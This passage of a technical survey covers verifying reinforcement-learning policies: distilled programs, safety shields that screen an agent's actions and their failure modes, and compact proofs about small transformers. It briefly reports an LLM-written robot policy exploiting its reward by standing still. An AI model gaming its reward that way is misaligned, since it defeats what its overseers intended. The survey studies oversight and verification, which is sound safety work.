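2. NDPS lists short programs that fit the sketch and tunes their constants to match the recorded actions. It races the closest matches and starts from the one that earns the most reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. For each situation it meets, the network supplies the action it would have taken, and NDPS adds these pairs to the record.
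4. NDPS tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one closest to the network's actions over the whole record.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 comes from DAGGER, the algorithm that VIPER also builds on. Without this step, or without the sketch, the search found in 12 hours no program that could finish a race. Without the network, it found one that took more than twice as long as the network to finish on the easier of two training tracks, and none that could finish on the harder track, Aalborg.

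### Reading the controller

NDPS found this acceleration program on Aalborg. It is slightly rearranged here, with "speed" meaning engine speed:

```
1  if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
2      target = 0.44
3  otherwise:
4      target = 0.40
5  error  = target - latest speed
6  past   = sum of the last five errors
7  change = previous speed - latest speed
8  accelerate by 3.97*error + 0.01*past + 48.79*change
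```

Lines 1 to 4 set a target engine speed. TORCS measures position on a scale from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other, so on a track ten metres wide, 0.001 is half a centimetre. The higher target therefore probably applies only briefly.

Line 5 computes how far the engine is below its target, and line 6 adds up recent shortfalls. Line 7 is negative when the engine is speeding up. Line 8 combines the three, giving line 7 by far the largest weight. Suppose the car is off the centre line and its last five engine speeds were 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38. The command is then 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.20 − 48.79 × 0.01, or about −0.41. The car eases off although the engine is still below its target, because its speed is rising quickly.

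The matching steering program is a single PID controller that uses only the car's distance from the centre line. Neither program uses any information about the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before a bend. It can only hold an engine speed low enough for the bends it meets. A reviewer who reads the eight lines would expect trouble on a track with a sharp enough bend, even if the car had never crashed in a test.

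### Lap times and unfamiliar tracks

The program was slower than the network on both training tracks but steered much more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on the easier track and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. When Verma and colleagues simulated faulty sensors by blocking the engine-speed and position readings half the time on the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. On four tracks that neither had driven before, the program finished its laps and the network crashed every time.

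These results favour deploying the program, but they also show that it describes the network poorly. Someone using it to predict the network's driving on the four new tracks would have wrongly expected safe laps on all of them.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program did well on new tracks because it drove slowly, not because it was a program. They trained new, more cautious networks with half the usual weight on forward speed. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of the cautious networks that finished each new track.

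| Track | Original network | NDPS program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | crashed | 1:41 | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:52 | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed | 3:17 | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:20 | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages cover only the networks that learned to finish their training track, which were 13 of 30 on the first track and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Most of these also finished the new tracks, so a policy does not have to be a program to drive on unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS programs would also crash on new tracks if the search were better at finding fast programs.

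### Properties that a short program makes easy to prove

Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 at the next step. A reader can check this by hand. Changes that small can move the three terms in line 8 by at most about 0.32 in total. Switching between the two targets adds 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16, for a total of about 0.48. The researchers knew of no tool that could verify their network, which had three layers of 600 units each, in a reasonable time.

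They also proved that the acceleration command stays between about −55 and 53. They acknowledge that this bound is not very useful, because the simulator limits commands to a fixed range anyway. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the road, which would require a model of how the car moves.

### Programs with a proof of safety

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) included such a model and made the proof part of the search. The proof uses an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, and a system in the set at one step is still in it at the next. A system that starts in the set therefore never becomes unsafe, however long it runs. For the corridor robot that always goes right, cells 1 to 5 form an inductive invariant.

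Their main example is an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright. The state consists of the pole's angle η and its angular velocity ω. The pole starts within 20 degrees of vertical and must stay within 90. From a trained network, the method extracted a one-line program:

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the pole leans to the right and is moving to the right, both terms push it left. To find the two constants, the method repeatedly changes them slightly at random, runs the changed programs, and moves towards values that bring the program's actions closer to the network's. It also applies a large penalty for any unsafe state.

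A solver then looks for a polynomial E(η, ω) that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E ≤ 0 form the invariant. If the solver finds no suitable polynomial, the method picks one starting state and keeps halving the region around it until it finds a program that it can prove safe there. It then looks for a starting state that the proof does not cover, treats it as a counterexample even though the program may be safe from that state, and fits another program around it. The final program has one branch for each invariant. It has three branches for a stricter task in which the pole may lean no more than 23 degrees.

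These proofs cover runs of any length, whereas the proof about the cart-pole tree covers only ten steps, but they apply to a simplified model. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues replaced the more complicated terms in the equations of motion with polynomials and calculated the movement in short time steps.

They do not require the program to match the network's performance, and they warn that a proof about the program does not automatically carry over to the network. In the stricter task, the network let the pole lean too far in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs, which the program provably never does. The difference comes from the search, whose penalty pushes the program away from the network's behaviour wherever that behaviour is dangerous. The program is therefore likely to describe the network least accurately in the states that matter most to a safety case.

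Zhu and colleagues use the program to guard the network instead. At each step, software predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program's action replaces it. Eight of their 15 networks violated safety when they ran alone, and the guard prevented every violation. In the stricter pendulum task, the program took over only 65 times in five million decisions. Keeping the network improved performance. On cart-pole, the guarded network took 681 steps on average to settle, compared with 1,913 for the program alone.

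The invariant is more useful than the program for a safety argument about the network. If engineers could prove that the network's actions never take the system out of the invariant, the network would be safe even if it never chose the same action as the program.

### Programs that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which turns a network into a short Python program that people can edit. The program is a decision tree written as if-statements. Unlike an ordinary tree, it can test the difference between two features, so a single test can check whether the ball is above the paddle. On Atari games, ordinary trees of similar size scored far below the networks, while INTERPRETER's 64-node programs matched or beat the networks in six of eight games. The programs failed to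 control two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

In the Pong program, one of the six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which the researchers replaced with the height of the ball. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stopped moving. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they added one line that sends the submarine up once it has picked up a diver. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

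These edits improve the program but don't change the network. The Pong network still depends on the opponent's paddle, so the edited program no longer describes the network, though it could replace it.

The same paper offers an unusually clear test of description because the target was a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The rule gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program gave the same amounts as the expert in every test, a fidelity of 100%. But the program's conditions use quantities such as nitrogen minus days since planting and nitrogen minus plant mass, while the rule as described needs only the date. The program and the expert could therefore disagree in a season when the crop grew unusually slowly. Kohler and colleagues report that an agricultural expert found the program's important features sensible, which shows that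 a plausible description can easily pass review despite such a mismatch.

### Measuring readability without readers

Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program as easier to interpret than three alternatives. However, the Ms. Pac-Man study showed that such ratings are weak evidence that readers have understood a policy, and user studies are expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* proposes two measurements that don't require human readers. The time a computer takes to choose an action approximates the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes approximates the effort of reading the whole program.

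Before taking these measurements, the researchers "unfolded" each policy by writing out every operation in plain Python. Without this step, policies of the same type received almost the same score regardless of size. After unfolding, small trees took less time per decision than neural networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No single type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. In Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers, none of the distilled policies reached the target score. A safety team therefore has little reason to commit to trees or programs before trying both on its own system.

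Both measurements are of effort, and a reader can follow every step of a program and still be misled. The fertiliser program would score well on both because it is short and fast, but its tests use the wrong quantities.

### Loops and memory

None of the programs described so far contains a loop that repeats a different number of times depending on the situation. NDPS programs always add up the same number of readings, and the programs of Zhu and colleagues only choose between formulas. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* that trees cannot express repetition on their own and that templates such as the NDPS sketch rule out most programs. Their system, LEAPS, uses a language with "while" and "repeat" to control Karel, a simple robot on a grid. A rule such as "while the way ahead is clear, move" works in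 a corridor of any length. LEAPS searches for programs using only reward and has no network to imitate, so its programs do not describe an existing policy.

Loops did not guarantee success on larger grids. Rajabpour and colleagues report that programs found on small grids kept perfect scores on 100-by-100 grids in two of five tasks, but in a harvesting task their average score fell from 0.45 to zero. Rajabpour and colleagues then trained simple networks that received only what the programs could sense, plus the networks' own last action. These networks kept perfect scores in four of the five tasks, which suggests that restricting the inputs helped generalisation more than the loops did.

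Programs had a clearer advantage in a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember the places it has visited. A search guided by a language model found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places still to explore. This algorithm solved mazes of both sizes tested, while a network with memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the smaller mazes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

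Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) proved that short programs always exist for one class of problems. In these problems, an agent has to reach a target region on a flat map divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. The best route may spiral around the target many times. The programs consist of loops of the form "follow these rules until you reach this edge". In one example, the best route crosses one region twice, first to the right and later to the left. A rule with one action per region cannot produce this route, but a program can, because its current loop serves as memory.

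For every solvable map of this kind, some program produces a route with the fewest possible moves. The program's size grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of regions, however long the route is. The proof assumes that each stored coordinate takes a fixed amount of space, and it covers only two-dimensional maps without chance events. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could come close to the best route, and they name methods for verifying such programs as a next step. All the safety proofs described earlier are for programs without open-ended loops.

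### Missing features and missing exceptions

Like a decision tree, a program can use only the features that its language includes. The NDPS sketch allows sensor readings but not, for example, the name of the track, so no program that fits the sketch could show that a network had learned to recognise its training track. Kohler and colleagues give a similar example from Seaquest, where the submarine can run out of oxygen. If the list of objects leaves out the oxygen gauge, the program cannot contain a rule about oxygen.

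Preferring short programs can remove rules for untested situations, as pruning a decision tree can. When two NDPS programs have lap times within a second of each other, the method keeps the one with fewer if-statements. It would therefore drop a rule for another car stopped on the track if no car stopped there during the test laps.

### Policies written by language models

Designing a suitable language takes skill, and *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that these languages and templates limit what a policy can express. Some recent systems avoid the problem by having a language model write the policy in Python. In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the objects in an Atari game and the available actions, but no demonstration or rules. The model wrote a program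 and revised it up to 20 times, each time using a record of how the program had played.

One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points because the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five steps later and halved the margin within which the paddle stays still. The revised program won the next game by 18 points. Later revisions often made programs worse. Across the six titles tested, 72% of games scored below the best so far in that run, so the researchers kept the best program from each run.

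For simulated robots, a more capable model wrote the features and a separate search set the numerical weights. One program for a humanoid robot scored 473 points while typically finishing 0.44 metres behind where it started, because the reward included points for every step the robot stayed upright. A readable program can therefore do the wrong thing if the reward gives points for it, just as a network can.

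Other systems give the model more information and tools. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the model rewrites policies for several agents at once, and its programs can use the full state of the environment and ready-made functions such as route-finding.

These programs are themselves policies, with no underlying network. A language model could also write a program to describe an existing network, but it might write a plausible rule instead of the one the network follows, like the model that described an exploring robot as a rescuer. In Pong, that plausible rule would probably be the ball rule.

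Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, reduced this risk by checking every program against the trained agent's actions. They cut recordings of the agent into short stretches and searched for programs that fit each stretch, using several methods, including a language model trained on code. A program counted as correct only if it reproduced every action in the stretch. They kept the stretches short so that they could find programs at all, and left extracting a complete policy to future work. Each program is evidence only about the steps it reproduces, and two programs that match the same three steps may produce different actions at the fourth.

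## Shielded agents: describing the safety rule instead of the policy

A safety argument can rest on a list of permitted actions for each state, as long as the policy always chooses from the list. Proving this about a large network may be impossible. A shield makes the proof unnecessary, because it checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that is not on the list. The programs that guarded Zhu and colleagues' networks worked in much the same way.

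Most shields are lookup tables too large for anyone to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) turns these tables into small decision trees. The trees explain the shield but not the network.

### From risks to permitted actions

To build a shield, engineers need a safety property, such as "never hit the object ahead", and a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Software then calculates the least achievable risk from every state s. This is the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent acts as safely as possible throughout:

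risk(s, h) = minimum over all policies of P(violation within h steps of s)

The risk of a particular action a is the average risk of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The engineers choose a threshold λ, and the software sorts the states into four classes:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk of at most λ.
- **Critical:** some actions have a risk of at most λ and others exceed it.
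- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds λ, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the violation has already happened.

The shield permits every action in a safe state and only actions within the threshold in a critical state. In a dangerous state, it permits only the least risky action, though engineers could choose a fixed fallback instead, such as braking or landing.

Rieder and colleagues give the example of a car at position 3 with an object at position 7, four metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, and from there it hits the object within two steps even if it brakes. These numbers fit a car that covers two metres per step and needs two more metres, over two steps, to stop. For such a car, the choice between braking and keeping speed looks like this:

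| Distance to object | Brake now | Keep speed for one step, then brake | Within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Collision | Collision | Neither |
| 3 m | Stops 1 m short | Collision | Brake |
| 4 m | Stops 2 m short | Collision | Brake |
| 5 m | Stops 3 m short | Stops 1 m short | Both |
| 6 m | Stops 4 m short | Stops 2 m short | Both |

In the original example, all distances from 3 to 10 metres are critical, presumably because accelerating is still too risky at the longer ones.

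The lookahead h has to be long enough to detect a collision while the car can still avoid it. At four metres, the collision comes three steps after the car decides to keep its speed. A shield with a two-step lookahead would permit that decision, and one step later no action could prevent the collision.

### Three levels of explanation

The Level 1 tree shows why a state is risky by sorting states into the four classes. For the car, a state is risky because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. A Level 2 tree covers the states in one critical or dangerous leaf of the Level 1 tree and shows which actions the shield permits there. When the object is less than five metres away, the shield permits only braking.

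Level 3 shows what could happen if the agent took a blocked action and then acted as safely as possible. For the car, it shows the move to position 5 and then the collision. When outcomes depend on chance, software collects the most probable routes to a violation until their total probability passes the threshold. In Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, each move has a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction. Rieder and colleagues set the threshold at 7.5%. In one cell, the routes that begin with a move north and end in a hole have a total probability of 8%, so the shield blocks that move.

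The table compares the number of lookup-table entries in each shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The highway shields keep a car 20 metres from other vehicles, and the taxiing shields keep an aircraft near the centreline, in two versions of the task. All six shields use a threshold of zero and an unlimited lookahead.

| Benchmark | Shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees (average) |
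|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest shield, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.

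Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. The hierarchy makes it quicker to look up one situation, but it may not shorten the whole description, because each critical or dangerous leaf needs its own Level 2 tree. With two lanes and variable speed, the Level 2 trees average 33 nodes and one has 81, so there must be at least three, or about 99 nodes. The Level 1 tree brings this to about 108, hardly fewer than the 113 in the single tree. A reviewer who has to approve the entire rule might prefer the single tree. Even the largest single tree has only 277 tests, which would take about 46 minutes to read at ten seconds each.

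The trees are small partly because people supplied useful features, such as the distance left before the car must brake. Rieder and colleagues note that adding a feature for special cases involving lane changes would shrink the largest Level 1 tree drastically, but that writing such a feature takes detailed knowledge of the task. In Frozen Lake, the trees stayed small on large grids when about 4% of the cells were holes but grew when 20% were. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a study with human readers to future work.

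### Whether the trees match the shield

The Level 1 trees classify every state in the model correctly. Rieder and colleagues do not explicitly say the same about Level 2, but each leaf of a Level 2 tree gives a set of permitted actions, and the shield is a finite lookup table, so engineers can compare the two entry by entry. A Level 3 tree is incomplete by design. It contains only enough routes to justify blocking an action, so the total risk it shows may be lower than the action's real risk.

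Rieder and colleagues also plan to produce compact explanations for the states that a trained policy visits most often. These explanations would be less suitable for a safety case because they could leave out rare but critical states, such as the corridor robot's cell 1.

### What engineers no longer need to know about the policy

A shield removes the disagreement term Hε from the bound p + Hε. Because the shield is part of the deployed system, the safety argument doesn't need a separate description to predict what the network will do. If the threshold is zero, the lookahead is unlimited, and the agent starts from a state with no risk, then every permitted action leads to another state with no risk. The proof then holds for any network, including one retrained later, provided that every action passes through the shield and the brakes or motors carry out what the shield permits.

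The agent's goal also no longer matters for the stated property. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to go right instead of going to the door, and it moves to the building where the stairs are on the right. A shield built from that building's floor plan will stop it in the last cell before the stairs, but the parcel will still not arrive.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains why delivery is harder to enforce. A safety property fails at a definite moment, such as when a robot falls, so a shield can block the action that would cause the failure. No single moment shows that a robot will never deliver its parcel, because it might still do so later. A shield that intervened might interrupt a robot that was about to succeed. Setting a deadline would turn delivery into a safety property.

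The agent could still cause harms that the property omits. The highway shield keeps the car away from other vehicles, but its property does not cover pedestrians or an ambulance that needs to pass. Engineers still need evidence about the policy to know whether the agent might cause such harms.

The property also has to be stated correctly. Rieder and colleagues give the aircraft's greatest permitted distance from the centreline as 0.8 metres in one place and 80 decimetres in another, which is ten times as far. This is probably a slip, but a shield that enforced the larger limit would not support a claim that the aircraft stays within the smaller one.

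### Errors in the model

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the robot's shield still used the first building's floor plan, it would block the left-hand end of the corridor and let the robot fall down the stairs on the right.

Rieder and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they trained agents behind the highway shields, there were a few crashes in the version with three lanes and variable speed, although the threshold of zero should have prevented any. They attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in their model of the simulator, even though they had already added the agent's previous action to the state to make the model more precise. They could not train agents on the taxiing task because its simulator is closed-source, so those shields had no comparable test.

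A shield also needs an entry for every state the system may reach. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, partly because engineers leave out features that do not affect safety. For a delivery drone, the researchers suggest leaving out temperature and destination. This choice needs its own justification, since temperature would matter if cold weather drained the battery enough to make the drone fall.

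Engineers often have to estimate the model's probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using single best estimates compromises the guarantee, so it builds the shield from a range of models that contains the true one with high confidence. In an example from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action until more data narrow the range. The paper's method still assumes that engineers know which states can follow each action, and estimates only how likely each one is.

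Finally, the shield must receive the right state. If a camera reports that the object is six metres away when it is really four, the shield will let the car keep its speed, and the car will crash. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception system returns a set of possible states instead of one, sized so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set, so the car must brake if the set is four, five and six metres.

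The chosen probability holds only if the images the camera takes in use resemble the calibration images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that conditions in use never exactly match the data behind a model of perception errors. A safety case for a shielded agent therefore needs much of the same evidence about distributions as a policy description, but for the environment and sensors instead of the network.

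### How small risks add up

A threshold of zero can be too strict. For example, Rieder and colleagues acknowledge that complete safety is impossible on Frozen Lake's slippery grid. But with a higher threshold, the shield limits the risk of each decision, which is different from limiting the risk of a whole run.

Könighofer and colleagues show the difference with an agent that makes four decisions in a row, each between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole run is also 0.1, so the agent can take B once without exceeding it. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could take A from then on, and it permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

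The calculation behind the shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but nothing forces the agent to do so. Brorholt and colleagues note that this kind of shield has no memory, so it doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on how far the risk can grow. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has an action within the threshold, then over H steps

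P(violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^H

The four-step example reaches this limit exactly. With a threshold of 1% and runs of 100 steps, the limit is 63%. Lowering it to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.01%. A longer lookahead does not lower the limit. The formula does not apply to a shield like Rieder and colleagues' once the agent enters a dangerous state, because the shield then permits an action whose risk exceeds the threshold.

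One remedy is to give each run a fixed allowance of risk. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the allowances for the individual steps sum to at most ε, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes that a backup policy can meet the same limit from every starting state.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much a shield's memory can matter. In a power-management task, an agent trained without regard to safety had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state, and the limit was 1%. A standard shield, which blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available, permitted everything the agent did, so the probability stayed at 47.9%. A shield that used the run's history reduced it to 1.0% and still permitted 79% of the agent's choices. A shield with a threshold of zero permitted 77%, so tolerating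 some risk gained little here.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield enforcing an accident limit above zero cannot avoid interfering with some policies that already meet the limit. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the limit on accidents is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action only in the first room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always causes an accident. An agent that chooses the harmful action in the first room could be following either policy. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy. If it permits the action, it must block the harmful action in the second room, which interferes with a policy that takes the harmful action only there and so also meets the limit.

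If the limit is zero, a shield can keep every policy safe without interfering with any policy that is already safe. If the limit is above zero, no shield can do both in every environment. To avoid needless interference, engineers would have to know what the policy would do in situations it did not encounter, and they had hoped a shield would make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

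## Transformers: from a proved description of a small model to claims about large ones

Trees, programs and policy summaries describe a network by its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what calculation they perform. Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how accurate a small transformer is. (This is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) Today's large language models are also transformers, which raises the question of whether developers could prove something similar about them.

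### Picking the largest of four numbers

The transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The task has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check every one. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on this task from different random starting weights. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

Each network has a single attention layer, which gives every number in the input a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1. Each number then adds points to the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, and the network outputs the answer with the most points.

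The researchers found that the networks attend most to large numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 12, 30 and 31, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest. Even with one 31 and three 30s, 31 gets about 53%. Copying means each number adds more to its own score than to the score of any other answer, so the output is 31.

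This explanation is slightly incomplete. Copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6, which matters in the roughly 0.01% of inputs where all four numbers are smaller. The order of the numbers also has a slight effect on attention, and the last number has a small direct effect on the answer. These effects contribute almost nothing to accuracy. Removing the effect of order on attention raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

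### Assuming the worst about everything unexplained

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

These proofs use the network's own weights, so they apply to the network without the separate error bound that a proof about a decision tree needs. A poor explanation lowers the figure that the researchers can prove, but it cannot make the result false.

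The proof stays valid because it assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of the calculation scores the right answer 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 3. The proof then counts the network as correct on this input. If the unexplained parts could reduce the lead by 6, the proof would count the network as wrong, although it might well be right. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means removing the unexplained parts and checking that the network still works. Gross and colleagues call their stricter version "pessimal ablation" because it gives those parts the most damaging values possible.

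The simplest proof runs the network on every input and uses no explanation of how the network works. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A much shorter proof uses the structure of the attention layer. In the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40, and the network produces its answer at the position of the last number, 25. The proof uses simpler inputs that keep these two numbers and contain at most one other, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original too, because, roughly, a mixture of 12 and 7 cannot harm the answer more than the worse of the two does alone. The calculation covers at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of largest, last and other number, with a few variants of each. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and proves an accuracy of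 95.3%.

Still shorter proofs have to avoid going through all those combinations, and they prove much less. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the structure of the attention layer | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Treat pairs of numbers separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
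| Also simplify the attention pattern | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the last number's direct effect | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Simplify the direct effect, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The last result is equivalent to certifying about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

A small example shows why it matters how a proof combines worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead. In situation A, the first contributes 10 points and the second contributes between −1 and 1. In situation B, the first contributes 0 and the second between 9 and 11. The lead is never less than 9. A crude proof adds the worst value of each part, 0 and −1, which gives a lower bound of −1. But those two values can't occur together, because they come from different situations. A better method first adds the second part's average in each situation to the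 first part's contribution, which gives 10 in both. It then subtracts 1 for the remaining variation, which gives the correct minimum of 9.

The proofs also give researchers a way to grade an explanation, because a more faithful explanation led to a better bound. In these networks, one simple pattern in the attention weights, which depends only on the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Some of the short proofs keep only this pattern, and they guaranteed higher accuracy for networks in which it was more dominant, without being any longer.

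Ordinary testing, though, estimates average accuracy better than a compact proof does. A sample of 10,000 random inputs would estimate the accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. The 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. But the proof certifies millions of specific inputs without anyone running them, which random testing cannot do.

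### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues identify compounding error as a key obstacle to proofs of this kind. The attention calculation multiplies four tables of numbers, each close to a simple pattern, and their product is also close to one. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and kept only a limit on the size of each error, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful.

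Longer calculations make this worse. If an explanation describes every step to within 1%, the worst-case error is about 4% after four steps (1.01⁴ − 1) and about 170% after 100 steps (1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1). If the errors were random and independent, they would largely cancel, and the total would typically be about 10%. To use the smaller figure in a proof, researchers would have to show that the errors do cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they do. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. A safety case that did so would no longer rest on a proof, and its writers would have to justify the estimates.

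In a network with many layers, each layer can also magnify the errors it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) expresses this as

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, which is a thousand times the error from a single layer. The bound p + Hε for imitated policies grows with the number of steps in a run, whereas this one can multiply with every layer. A proof about a long piece of text from a language model would have to deal with both.

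### Proofs from automatically extracted features

Later researchers applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition on a clock face. Two earlier teams had explained how such networks work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that both explanations had seemed valid, although the mechanisms they described were inconsistent. Wu and colleagues then found a more detailed explanation that led to a better bound without a longer proof. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, both earlier explanations were incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for several qualities of a good explanation at once.

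All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* offers a way to automate that work by turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of the original network as a combination of "features" from one shared list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

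The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They could not obtain a useful bound for the whole model, but they could for individual multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, in which each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function.

The main difficulty is that several features usually affect the same neuron at once. The proof treats the strongest feature as the only one and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the input to a neuron. Penalising overlap during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description, and to 80% with about 20% more error. With a moderate penalty, the strongest features alone preserved 63% of the full description's performance in a middle layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary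 crosscoder.

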